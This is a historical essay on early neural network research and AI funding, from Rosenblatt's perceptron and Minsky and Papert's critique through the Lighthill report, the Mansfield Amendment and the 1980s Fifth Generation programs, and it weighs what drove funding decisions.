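A perceptron sorts patterns into classes. Rosenblatt's first machine, the Mark I, had 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid. Largely random wiring connected them to 512 association units, each of which switched on if the signal from its sensors was strong enough. The association units fed eight response units, which gave the machine's answer. Only the connections into the response units could change, which is why engineers call this a single-layer network. Each of these connections had a weight, which a small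 motor adjusted by turning a component much like a volume knob.

A response unit multiplies each input v by the weight w of its connection and adds up the results. Its output o is 1 if the total reaches a threshold θ, and 0 if it does not:

o = 1 if w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … ≥ θ; otherwise o = 0

During training, someone supplies the correct output t for each example. The rule for changing each weight is:

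new w = old w + η(t − o)v

Here η is a fixed step size. If the output was correct, t − o is zero and the weights don't change. If the unit gave 0 and should have given 1, the weights of all the active inputs go up, and if it gave 1 and should have given 0, they go down. The weights of inactive inputs stay the same because their v is zero.

Suppose a unit has two light sensors and should output 1 only when light falls on the left sensor alone. Both weights start at 0, the threshold is 0.5 and the step size is 1.

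| Step | Left, right sensor | Total | Output | Correct output | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, −1 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, −1 |
| 5 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, −1 |

With the final weights the unit gets all four patterns right. Step 3 undid what the unit had learned in step 1, so it is not obvious that such corrections ever end. Rosenblatt's convergence theorem of 1960 states that if any set of weights classifies every example correctly, the rule finds such a set after a finite number of corrections, provided that every example keeps recurring. Minsky later said that he had not believed this at first and that he had "tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt for guessing it. Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff at Stanford independently published a related rule in 1960.

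### Why one layer is not enough

The theorem helps only if suitable weights exist. For some simple tasks they don't, and the standard example is exclusive-or, in which the unit should output 1 when exactly one of its two sensors is lit. This puts four conditions on the weights:

- With neither sensor lit, the total is 0 and must fall short of the threshold, so θ is greater than 0.
- With only the left sensor lit, w₁ must be at least θ.
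- With only the right sensor lit, w₂ must be at least θ.
- With both lit, w₁ + w₂ must be less than θ.

The second and third conditions make w₁ + w₂ at least 2θ. Since θ is positive, the sum is more than θ, which contradicts the fourth condition, so no amount of training can find weights that meet all four.

An extra unit between the sensors and the output solves the problem. This hidden unit switches on only when both sensors are lit, and its connection to the output unit has a weight of −2. If the sensors' weights are 1 and the threshold is 0.5, one lit sensor gives a total of 1, and two give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, as required. But here a person chose what the hidden unit does. Rosenblatt's rule cannot learn this, because the trainer knows the correct output, t, only for the last unit. Nobody found a reliable way around this in the 1960s.

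### The Navy's announcement

Rosenblatt had not yet built the Mark I when he met the press in 1958. He simulated a perceptron on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704, a $2 million computer. The program received punched cards with a square on either the left or the right half. After 30 or 40 examples it had learned to tell left from right, and it was correct in 97 of 100 trials.

As Olazaran points out, a perceptron grouped patterns by how far they overlapped on the grid, not by their shape, so the program had not learned to recognize squares. If the cards had shown squares and triangles of about the same size, scattered over both halves, it could not have told them apart.

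The *New York Times* article opened by reporting that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the same article, which *perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025) quotes at more length, Rosenblatt made the milder claim that it would be possible in principle to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious. The opening sentence seems to have turned this possibility into something the Navy expected. Still, the remark was Rosenblatt's, and in a second *Times* article he also predicted that later perceptrons would recognize people and call out their names, and that translating speech was only one more step away, though a difficult one.

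Other reporters mixed accurate descriptions with inaccurate ones. The *Christian Science Monitor* explained the left-and-right test clearly, but then said the perceptron could identify things without human training, although Rosenblatt had just demonstrated how it was trained. In December *The New Yorker* called the perceptron "the first serious rival to the human brain ever devised". Rosenblatt told the magazine that love, hope and despair were beyond the machine. He added that his colleague Marshall Yovits, who managed the project at the Office of Naval Research, disapproved of "loose talk" about mechanical brains.

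Rosenblatt had made some of these promises before the press covered his work. In April 1957 he proposed the project to his employers at Cornell, writing that such devices should ultimately translate languages and bring together military intelligence. Dobson and Mosteirin date the Navy's funding from that July, a year before the first newspaper story. According to the press reports, spending was $40,000 for 1958 and was planned to be $100,000 for 1959, so the Navy had evidently decided on the increase before the coverage appeared.

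Many people at MIT thought that Rosenblatt mainly wanted press coverage, but Yovits told Olazaran that this "wasn't true at all". He said the agency had its own reasons for publicity, because government organizations must issue press releases "to continue to get public support", and publicizing good work leads to more support. The laboratory in Buffalo also welcomed the attention.

According to Yovits, the funder was already persuaded, and the articles were meant to help it justify its spending to others. That is plausible, and few officials have described this use of publicity so openly. But Yovits was speaking some thirty years later in answer to an old accusation, and he named no budget that the coverage had protected.

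The newspapers did not clearly bring in new research groups either. Charles Rosen of the Stanford Research Institute remembered Rosenblatt visiting uninvited in about 1959, while touring the country to persuade others to work on perceptrons. Rosenblatt particularly wanted engineers who could make a smaller adjustable weight, because the Mark I's 512 motors filled a room. Rosen's group took up the problem with a little money from the Office of Naval Research, followed by a larger Army contract from 1960. Rosenblatt's fame may have helped him get a hearing, but Rosen recalled the man and his talk rather than the publicity.

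### What the coverage cost Rosenblatt

Rosenblatt came to regret the 1958 stories. In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), he listed them among the reasons for scientists' hostility to his program. He compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and cited an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. He wrote that such headlines were "hardly designed to inspire scientific confidence".

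Rosenblatt's 1962 complaint about the press is the best evidence that the coverage did harm, because he wrote it at the time, before his field declined. But it concerns his reputation among scientists, and he mentions no lost grant. He was also less than fair to the reporters, since he made bold claims himself. In a 1959 paper he called the perceptron a machine "capable of having original ideas", and in June 1963 he told the *Chicago Tribune* that within five years a machine would do everything an office secretary and receptionist did.

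Rosenblatt's best-known opponent was Minsky, who had also attended the Bronx High School of Science. By the late 1950s their arguments at conferences were drawing an audience. Minsky had built a small learning machine from artificial neurons in 1951 but had since turned to symbolic AI. Rosen suspected that Minsky was jealous of "an upstart" winning fame in a field that Minsky had left after little success.

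Yovits recalled that people at MIT "disparaged everything" Rosenblatt did and much of what the Navy did to support him. An unnamed scientist told the historian Pamela McCorduck, whose book appeared in 1979, that Rosenblatt had been "a press agent's dream" and "a real medicine man". Rivals evidently used the publicity to suggest that he was not a serious scientist. But these accounts are later recollections of what people said. The critics' published arguments at the time were about results. Minsky argued in 1961 that randomly connected networks could probably never recognize, for example, a figure in two separate parts. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought* (1963), the main early collection of AI papers, because they considered progress in that work "barely discernible".

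### *Perceptrons* and the competition for money

In about 1963 Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had just joined him at MIT, began a thorough study of what perceptrons could not do. Both later said that money was part of the reason. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" but did not seem to be getting anywhere. Papert admitted in 1988 that there had been "some hostility" behind the work, and that he and Minsky had thought funding and effort were "being dissipated" on misleading attempts at practical uses. According to a 1981 profile of Minsky, the two had set out to kill the perceptron, or at least establish its limits, and Minsky saw this as a kind of social service to the field.

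People rarely volunteer such motives, so there is little reason to doubt them. The mathematics was right regardless. The resulting book, *Perceptrons* (1969), concerns machines in which each association unit receives signals from only part of the grid. Minsky and Papert thought a network was interesting only if it could combine many small, local observations into a judgment about the whole.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a perceptron cannot perform some tasks if each of its association units is connected to only some of the sensors. One such task is parity, deciding whether the number of lit sensors is odd, which for two sensors is the same as exclusive-or. To compute parity, at least one association unit must be connected to every sensor, so the computation cannot be purely local.

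Another is connectedness, deciding whether a figure is in one piece. Minsky and Papert drew four long figures that differ only at their ends. The first is in two pieces. In the second, a change to the left end joins the pieces, and in the third, a change to the right end does. The fourth has both changes and is again in two pieces. Suppose that each association unit receives input from an area too small to include both ends. For the perceptron to classify the second and third figures correctly, each change alone must raise the total to the threshold. Both changes together then raise it further, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected. The contradiction has the same form as the one for exclusive-or.

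An ordinary computer program can easily check whether all the black squares in an image are connected. It marks one black square, then its black neighbors, then theirs, and so on. If any black square is still unmarked at the end, the figure is not connected. Minsky and Papert emphasized this because it suggested that the difficulty came from perceptrons rather than from the problem.

H. D. Block, a Cornell mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. The book's cover showed two spiral patterns, one connected and one not, and it is almost impossible to tell by eye which is which. Block argued that Rosenblatt was trying to approximate human perception, so he would not have wanted a machine that went beyond it. This argument is a good defense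 of the perceptron as a model of the brain, but a weaker one of the perceptron as a useful machine, which is how Rosenblatt had also presented it to his funders.

Block's other, stronger objection was that Minsky and Papert had treated the single-layer machine as the finished structure, when Rosenblatt's group had regarded it as a "temporary handhold". On networks with several adjustable layers, the book offers only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and suggests that others find out whether this is correct. Widrow told Olazaran that he had found the proofs good mathematics but "pretty much irrelevant", because his own group had been working on more complicated networks, though by 1969 he had stopped trying to train them.

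### What each side received

Marvin Denicoff, who funded AI projects at the Office of Naval Research after Yovits left, said its grants in the 1960s were $40,000 or $50,000. ARPA could give hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions, and it gave MIT's AI group roughly $770,000 a year, at least fifteen times the size of a Navy grant. Fleck estimated that ARPA supplied about 75 percent of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964, and nearly all of its AI money went to symbolic work. These grants also bought computers, while Rosen's neural network group had no computer for running simulations until 1964.

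The figures for Rosenblatt's funding are uncertain. After Rosenblatt's death, Richard O'Brien, who headed his division at Cornell, said Rosenblatt had received "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year" in grants only a few years earlier. That is far more than Denicoff's numbers suggest, although it may include money for Rosenblatt's other research, such as attempts to transfer learned behavior between rats by injecting brain extracts. O'Brien blamed the loss of the grants on the Mansfield amendment, the 1969 law that restricted the basic research the military could support. Olazaran could not establish when the support fell. Dobson and Mosteirin report that the Navy kept funding Rosenblatt until 1971, so it did not cut him off altogether.

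Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before *Perceptrons* came out. He said this was because Rosenblatt "wasn't offering a large pay-off" in practical applications. His recollection is surprising, because newspapers had carried promises that Rosenblatt's machine would translate speech and do a secretary's job. If Denicoff was right, those promises either never reached the officials with the most money or did not impress them.

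Yovits instead reasoned that a large perceptron would have been "pointless" with the components then available. He also recalled that Rosenblatt never received a security clearance because he had been involved in the peace movement during the Korean War. The Navy supported him anyway, and neither official said that the lack of clearance had put off ARPA or cited press coverage as a reason for refusing him money.

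### Why researchers left the field

According to the usual account, Rosenblatt oversold the perceptron, Minsky and Papert refuted it, and funding moved to symbolic AI. Olazaran quotes a typical example from 1988, in which overblown claims "caused a lengthy setback" for the field.

Researchers knew about the limits of single-layer networks long before 1969. J. K. Hawkins used the exclusive-or function to explain them in a 1961 review, where he also noted that nobody had a general method for training the intermediate layers of multilayer networks. Rosenblatt listed fifteen unsolved problems in his 1962 book. He counted separating a figure from its background, which is closely related to connectedness, among the "most baffling".

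Two of the three main groups had also left the field by the time *Perceptrons* appeared. Widrow said his group "tried, and tried, and tried" to train networks with several adjustable layers "but never succeeded". In about 1965 he began to use his learning rule in antennas that tuned out interference, and it worked very well. Engineers at Bell Laboratories applied similar methods to telephone lines. At the Stanford Research Institute, Rosen's group had not solved the training problem either, and its money for neural networks was running out by 1965 or 1966. The group hired one of Minsky's former students to teach it symbolic programming, then spent up to two years persuading ARPA to pay for a mobile robot called Shakey, which *Life* made famous in 1970. Rosen said that ARPA was hard to persuade, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons.

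*Perceptrons* therefore came out when only Rosenblatt's group could answer it, and he died two years later. In Olazaran's account, this is how a book about single-layer machines came to be read as a verdict on all neural networks. Minsky and Papert sometimes encouraged that reading and sometimes regretted it. Minsky said in 1981 that thousands of papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". In 1988, when neural networks were back in favor, Papert complained that AI researchers had taken the book as proof that such networks were "universally bad".

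Olazaran is convincing about the order of events, but less so about their cause. He holds that technical superiority cannot explain who wins a scientific dispute, because superiority is what the dispute decides. He therefore attributes the outcome mainly to allies, such as ARPA and the makers of ever faster digital computers. Yet Widrow told him that he had given up because he had not succeeded in training several layers, and Rosen called the same problem "most critical". Perhaps no proof obliged them to stop, but they had worked for years on a problem they could not solve, while other work was going better. Olazaran's interviews also date from around 1989, when the revival of neural networks gave old opponents new reasons to justify themselves, although the papers by Hawkins and Rosenblatt confirm the main point about what people knew.

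Publicity seems to have had little effect on which research was funded. Dobson and Mosteirin write that the reporting "surely contributed" to a sense that the perceptron had been oversold, and Rosenblatt's preface supports this as far as scientists' opinions are concerned. But if overselling had decided funding, symbolic AI should have suffered too, since Simon also made bold forecasts in 1957. Instead, symbolic AI went on to receive most of the money. Rosenblatt's group, which had drawn the notorious headlines, also kept going longer than the other neural network groups.

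ARPA's preference for symbolic AI and the failure to find a practical way to train networks with several layers explain the decline better. The two probably reinforced each other, since larger grants would have paid for more work on training, and a solution would have made larger grants easier to win. A practical method for training several layers was one of the main reasons researchers returned to neural networks in the 1980s, which suggests that the lack of one was a major reason they had left.

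## Official reviews and the research cuts of the 1970s

On November 20, 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot that Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute had built with ARPA money. Shakey was a tall cabinet on wheels with a television camera, and it could plan a route through several rooms and push boxes around. Darrach called it the first electronic person and quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that within three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky denied saying this. Rosen thought the notoriety had helped the project.

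ARPA stopped funding the robot in 1972. It kept funding the group, but for a program that would guide a novice mechanic through a repair, which had a more obvious military use. If the notoriety helped Shakey, it helped for two years at most. The article doesn't seem to have made the researchers unwelcome at ARPA either. The change of subject fits better with Congress's 1969 demand for military relevance, which came a year before the article appeared.

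### The quarrels at Edinburgh

Britain's best-known robot of the period was FREDDY, at the University of Edinburgh. Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker who had worked with Turing, became director of the university's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in 1966. The theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins and the psychologist Richard Gregory left Cambridge to join him the next year. A large grant from the Science Research Council, which funded much of Britain's university science, helped establish the department.

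The partnership soon went wrong. Gregory had handled much of the routine administration, and when he left for Bristol in 1970 his colleagues disagreed over who should take it on. They also competed for time on the computers. According to the Royal Society archivist Jon Bushell, the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group into a separate department. Galanos quotes Jim Howe, another member of the Edinburgh school, as recalling that the council learned of the discord and ordered a review in response.

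In a 1982 study quoted in *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), James Fleck listed a "surfeit of publicity" among the reasons other departments at Edinburgh resented AI. But he thought AI's emphasis on research over teaching perhaps mattered most, because the other departments had heavy teaching loads. Fleck was describing the feelings of university colleagues, not the officials who awarded grants. The publicity could have hurt Michie's funding if those colleagues complained to the council, but Fleck's remark does not show that they did.

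The council also worried about buying Edinburgh an American computer. Edinburgh wanted a PDP-10 because most researchers in the United States used one and British machines could not run their programs. It was expensive, and buying it would have committed the council to a field it already doubted.

### How independent was the review?

In September 1971 the council's chairman, the physicist Brian Flowers, approached James Lighthill about an investigation of AI. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow and the noise made by moving air. He had never worked in AI, and Flowers wanted an outsider's view. Lighthill later charged for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day.

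Agar concluded from the private papers of Lighthill and Michie that the council had given Lighthill, an apparently independent reviewer, a preliminary steer. Haigh makes a stronger claim in Communications of the ACM, that the council wanted the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar also found that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, which might have led him to the same conclusions unprompted.

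Still, Lighthill knew what the report had done to Michie and approved. In 1982 he assured the council's chairman at the time that AI had flourished at Edinburgh after the report, "while Michie moved to the sidelines".

Michie objected to the procedure as well as the result. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) contrasted Lighthill with the ALPAC committee on machine translation, whose chairman knew the technology. He also claimed that the council already had a policy. In a review published in June 1972, its Computing Science Committee had picked out machine intelligence as one of three long-range subjects for more support. Michie said that Flowers had commissioned Lighthill personally and never referred the report to the full council, so the committee's policy formally remained in force.

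Both Lighthill and Longuet-Higgins mentioned the committee's review, so it certainly existed. But Michie exaggerated when he said that the council had already published it, since Flowers approached Lighthill nine months before publication. Michie himself says that Flowers had read it in draft. The council's computing advisers seem to have wanted to spend more on AI while its chairman was seeking a second opinion.

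### Lighthill's three categories

Lighthill finished his survey in 1972, and the council published it the next year with four replies, in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He divided AI research into three categories according to its purpose:

| Category | Purpose | Examples | Lighthill's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | Replace people in particular tasks | Recognizing speech, assembling products | Disappointing so far, but promising |
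| B: building robots, the "bridge" between A and C | Imitate human abilities without doing a useful job | Stacking blocks, playing chess | Failing |
| C: computer-based research on the central nervous system | Test theories about brains and minds | Models of vision and memory | Disappointing so far, but promising |

Category B was broader than its name suggests, because Lighthill counted programs as robots even if they had no body.

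He judged automation against ordinary engineering, which set a high standard. One British firm had used conventional control methods to build a system that landed aircraft more reliably than human pilots. The authorities had certified it only after they were convinced it would fail less than once in ten million landings.

Lighthill blamed much of AI's disappointing record on the *combinatorial explosion*, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. The possibilities he had in mind were the ways to group the items in a program's store of knowledge. A program can select 1,024 different sets from 10 facts (2¹⁰, counting the empty set), about a million from 20, and about 1.1 trillion from 40. A computer that checks a million sets per second would need about one second for 20 facts but nearly 13 days for 40. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about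 10 more facts in the same time.

Researchers dealt with the explosion by using heuristics, or rules of thumb. If a mathematician tells the program that only 15 of the 40 facts matter, 32,768 sets remain, and the computer can check them in about a thirtieth of a second. Lighthill agreed that such methods worked, but he credited the mathematician. The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs at an English county club. He thought this mainly reflected the skill of the people who had worked out how to score each position, while the computer contributed speed and reliability.

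Lighthill also based his case against category B on this. He found that programs succeeded only when people had given them detailed knowledge of one subject. The program DENDRAL, for instance, worked out the structure of molecules well because its designers had carefully studied the relevant chemistry. If success depends on knowledge of chemistry, researchers should work closely with chemists instead of looking for a general method. Lighthill saw no sign that work on robots and toy problems was producing such a method, so he expected AI to split within 25 years, with some of it joining engineering and the rest joining psychology and neurobiology.

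Lighthill discussed one apparent exception at length, a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that could converse in English about colored blocks on an imaginary table. He admired it but noted that a large computer was barely enough for a slow conversation about this tiny world. He thought the combinatorial explosion would defeat attempts to extend the method to much wider subjects.

Lighthill also wrote that publicized predictions had gone beyond what most researchers expected, and that their failure had embarrassed the field. But the forecasts he described in most detail came from letters that scientists had written to him in 1972. They raised the possibility of an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge in the 1980s, and of machine intelligence that exceeded human intelligence by 2000. These forecasts, which reached him directly rather than through journalists, were nearly as bold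 as the one that Minsky denied making to *Life*. Lighthill said that such letters made it wise to compare past predictions with results.

### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, argued that B should stand for "basic" research, meant to find the general principles behind intelligent behavior, whether or not they had an immediate use or matched the workings of the brain. He considered the failure of wild forecasts irrelevant to the value of what researchers had achieved. Researchers had also known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and finding good heuristics was part of their subject.

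This was a good answer to Lighthill's claim that category B had no clear aim of its own. But Sutherland weakened the case for funding it in Britain. He saw little first-class work there and thought much of the British research was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories. He advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million at once, and proposed sending young researchers to the United States and buying PDP-10 computers for them to use on their return.

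Michie rejected this low opinion of British research. He also thought Lighthill had misunderstood what robots were for. He wrote that AI researchers built robots to test ideas about intelligence, just as engineers build wind tunnels to test ideas in aerodynamics. He complained that Lighthill had read the work of leading Americans such as Minsky and McCarthy but had not asked for their opinions.

Michie's complaints about the inquiry are not entirely consistent. In 1973 he implied that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see the robotics work. In 1990 he wrote that Lighthill had asked to see the robot but had not wanted the project's leaders to operate or explain it.

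Michie had also helped create the classification he was attacking. In a 1964 survey of British computing research for the council, he drew the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. Agar thinks Lighthill must have based his own scheme on this picture, directly or indirectly.

The other two replies gave Michie little support. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill and called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a mixed set of activities. Longuet-Higgins praised most of the report and thought that AI's main scientific value lay in explaining human thought, a subject he named "cognitive science". He also had some sympathy for Sutherland's defense of basic research, so Bushell slightly oversimplifies in describing him as firmly on Lighthill's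 side. The council still had conflicting advice from two Edinburgh professors, Michie and Longuet-Higgins, in the same publication.

John McCarthy of Stanford replied in a 1974 review that anyone who took the three categories seriously would find that most AI researchers "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". The categories left out what he considered the field's main scientific task, studying problem solving independently of both its applications and the brain. But he agreed with part of the criticism. Some inventors of general-purpose methods had published predictions with specific dates and had been wrong, and he wished they would express their hopes more cautiously. McCarthy himself had bet £250 on the progress of computer chess by 1978, and he lost.

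The argument also reached television. In a BBC debate at the Royal Institution in London, dated June 1973, Lighthill faced Michie, Gregory and McCarthy.

### What Britain cut

FREDDY's funding ended in February 1973. The council published Lighthill's report that April, according to Michie, so neither the published report nor the televised debate could have caused the decision. But the report had been circulating in government departments and agencies since 1972 and could have influenced officials privately. Michie made his case in *New Scientist* on February 22. Rosen and other American researchers wrote to Flowers in protest in May and June.

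Ending FREDDY was odd by Lighthill's own principles. Its builders were using it to study computer-controlled assembly, and Lighthill had named factory assembly as one of the most promising areas of category A. Michie had also helped start a company to sell the department's software. Agar wonders whether Lighthill was unaware of this commercial work or chose to disregard it. Either way, how a reviewer classified a project could matter more than what the project did.

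The extent of the wider cuts is less clear. Michie wrote of a "wholesale shut-down" and a mass exodus of trained researchers to other countries. Bushell says that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. An overview published with the online version of the report describes a "massive loss of confidence" that lasted almost a decade, but adds that AI research continued. Lighthill told the council in 1982 that he believed Edinburgh's research had benefited. He and Michie both had reputations to defend. None of these accounts compares the council's annual spending on AI before and after the report.

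Britain lost FREDDY, and researchers left. It also gave up the expansion that the Computing Science Committee had recommended, and did not attempt another major AI program until 1982. But AI research continued in British universities. Edinburgh kept a department of artificial intelligence, and Longuet-Higgins carried on his research at Sussex, where he moved in 1974.

The quarrels at Edinburgh, the cost of an American computer and a skeptical chairman explain the British decision better than press coverage does. Lighthill also used exaggerated forecasts to support his argument, but he could have found these in his own correspondence rather than in the press.

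### The Mansfield Amendment

In the United States, the main change came from Congress through the Mansfield Amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield. Haigh dates it to 1973 and Galanos to 1969. Galanos is right, because the statute, Public Law 91-121, became law on November 19, 1969.

Section 203 of the act prohibited spending the money it authorized on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Congress softened this rule the next year with an act of October 1970, which required only that a project have, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense, a potential relationship to a military function.

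Congress acted almost two years before Flowers approached Lighthill, so the law was not part of an international reaction against AI that began with the Lighthill report, though a date of 1973 could make it look that way. Congress's motive had little to do with AI, since the rule covered all kinds of military research. During the Vietnam War, many people worried that the military was gaining too much influence over universities.

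Even the softer rule encouraged a move to mission-related work, meaning research that an agency can connect to one of its own tasks. ARPA had asked its favorite laboratories for few fixed results, but it now attached more conditions and wanted a clearer military justification. The repair program that followed Shakey fits this pattern, as does the 1971 speech recognition program, which had a definite task and a deadline.

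These examples also show that ARPA did not simply abandon AI. A laboratory could keep much of its money but lose the freedom to choose its own problems, and its members might remember that loss as a cut. Broken promises may have made officials apply the new rules more strictly, but Congress would have had the same reasons to pass the law even if newspapers had never mentioned thinking machines.

### Was there a first AI winter?

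In the conventional history, the first AI winter lasted from about 1974 to 1980, and the Lighthill report is often blamed for a collapse of funding in Britain and for making funders elsewhere more skeptical. Haigh doubts that one report about a controversial laboratory had such wide effects. He also asks whether AI research as a whole shrank.

His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the special interest group for AI of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the leading professional society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, nearly three times the 1973 figure. The ACM grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978, so its overall growth explains only part of SIGART's. By 1978, one in eleven ACM members belonged to SIGART.

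Haigh also used Google's Ngram viewer, which counts how often a phrase appears in a large collection of books. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, recovered by 1970 and then rose steadily until 1980. This is nearly the opposite of the conventional history, in which the mid-1960s were a golden age. Meanwhile, mentions of "cybernetics" and "automata" fell sharply, so writers were not becoming more interested in every subject connected with thinking machines.

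Both figures measure interest in AI rather than its funding. Joining SIGART cost far less than running a laboratory, and some members may have done no AI research. The count of book mentions also includes books that attacked the field. Haigh's figures are therefore good evidence against a general loss of interest, but they can't show that funding held up. Galanos also finds that AI became more popular in the late 1970s, and calls the period a winter "only in terms of AI funding".

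Interest in AI could grow even as leading laboratories suffered, because a few institutions received most of ARPA's AI grants, but many more universities had one or two people working on the subject. If three large laboratories with 100 researchers each lost a fifth of their staff while 100 smaller universities each hired one researcher, the large laboratories would lose 60 people and have good reason to speak of a crisis, but the field would grow by 40. Total spending might still fall if the new researchers needed less money and smaller computers than the ones who left.

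The large laboratories also had more influence on how people remembered the decade. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference in 1977, but most of the invited speakers were founders of the field or their former students. Haigh points out that researchers from such laboratories were the most likely to give keynote lectures and write memoirs. A historian who relied on those memoirs would learn much more about lost ARPA contracts than about new AI courses at universities that had never taught the subject.

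Haigh suspects that online summaries, rather than scholarly histories, did the most to spread the idea of a 1970s winter. The idea is older than those summaries, at least for Britain. In 1990 Michie was already calling the years after the Lighthill report an "AI winter", which fits what happened to his own laboratory. But if a winter requires a fall in both funding and interest, the evidence does not support one for AI research as a whole.

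## Foreign competition and the expert systems boom of the 1980s

In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented plans for a national AI project at a conference in Tokyo. Funders in Britain and the United States had demanded more practical results from AI researchers for much of the 1970s. Within three years of the Tokyo conference, both countries were paying for large computing programs of their own, and expert systems had given AI its first commercial boom.

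Officials find it harder to refuse funding for a promised technology when a foreign rival is developing it. Suppose an official thinks a proposed technology has a one in ten chance of working. If nobody else is developing it, the official can wait and lose little. But if another country is, the official's country could lose an industry that already employs thousands of people by waiting, and even a one in ten chance of that may seem worth spending money to avoid. The rival's spending also looks like evidence that the technology is feasible, though this evidence can be weak because the rival may have listened to the same researchers.

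### Japan's Fifth Generation project

MITI called its project Fifth Generation Computer Systems, a name that implied a successor to machines built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips. According to Garvey, the ministry planned to spend $500 million over ten years on new hardware and on AI software for the Japanese society of the 1990s. It wanted computers that could draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge and that people could address in ordinary language. A major goal was to make computers easier to use in Japanese, which was hard to type because it has thousands of characters. The plan was for basic research and included no commercial products.

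MITI's planners had consulted Western specialists, including Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who had recommended expert systems to German researchers in 1980. They based the project loosely on his work. In an invited speech at the Tokyo conference, Feigenbaum praised the project and called for more international collaboration. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. Japan's interest rested partly on Feigenbaum's own advice, so it was poor independent evidence that expert systems would succeed.

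### Promises and threats

Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published their warning as a book, *The Fifth Generation*, in 1983. They argued that knowledge would soon matter more than raw materials to a nation's wealth, and that Japan had to dominate the computer industry because it had few natural resources. They concluded that Japan's project was an attempt to become the world's leading industrial power. In their view, the United States might end up as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They called for an American program on the scale of the space shuttle.

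Their argument shows at most why Japan would want to lead in AI, and gives no reason to think ten years of basic research would put it in the lead.

Garvey explains the book as a threat, which Feigenbaum used because AI researchers had broken too many promises by the 1970s for funders to believe new ones. He considers threats and promises roughly equivalent, because both are statements about the future that commit the speaker to a course of action. But Feigenbaum was warning Americans about what Japan would do, not threatening them, and a warning doesn't commit the speaker to anything. His warning also contained a promise, because the Japanese project could endanger American industry only if AI worked. In an October 1983 review, Joseph Weizenbaum, an AI researcher turned critic of the field, recognized the promise and pointed out that leading American researchers had described the same ambitions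 as nearly achieved 25 years earlier.

Garvey is more convincing about why the warning worked. Japanese cars and electronics had already taken markets from American companies, so readers could easily imagine the same happening with computers. The computing press had also raised the theme before the book appeared. In August 1982 the president of the Association for Computing Machinery published a letter to members titled "The Challenge of the Fifth Generation", which Garvey considers hysterical. In November 1983 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for engineers, ran a special report on the competing national programs. It called a new consortium of American companies the "most direct business counter" to the Japanese project.

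### The responses in America and Europe

Garvey gives the Japanese and European budgets below. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, report the American ones.

| Program | Budget | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | $500 million | Ten years |
| MCC (American companies) | $300 million | First eight years |
| Strategic Computing (DARPA) | $1 billion | 1983–1993 |
| Alvey (Britain) | $500 million | Five years |
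| ESPRIT (European Community) | $1.5 billion | Five years |

The four responses cost about $3.3 billion, more than six times the Japanese budget, though much of this money went to chips and other computing research rather than AI.

The consortium that *IEEE Spectrum* described, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), grew out of a meeting of eighteen industry leaders in Florida in early 1982. William Norris of Control Data had called the meeting partly because of Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory. Dertouzos recalled that when he learned of the Japanese plan, he "got on the horn and started screaming". MCC's members wanted the benefits of Japanese-style joint research, but many did not want government money or the interference that came with it. Each company paid $150,000 to join, a fee that later rose to $1 million, and then invested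 in the research it wanted.

MCC's most ambitious AI project was Cyc, an attempt to give a computer everyday knowledge by writing it down as millions of facts and rules. Haigh says in Communications of the ACM that Cyc received more than $500 million from MCC. That figure is hard to believe if MCC's members spent only $300 million on all its research over eight years.

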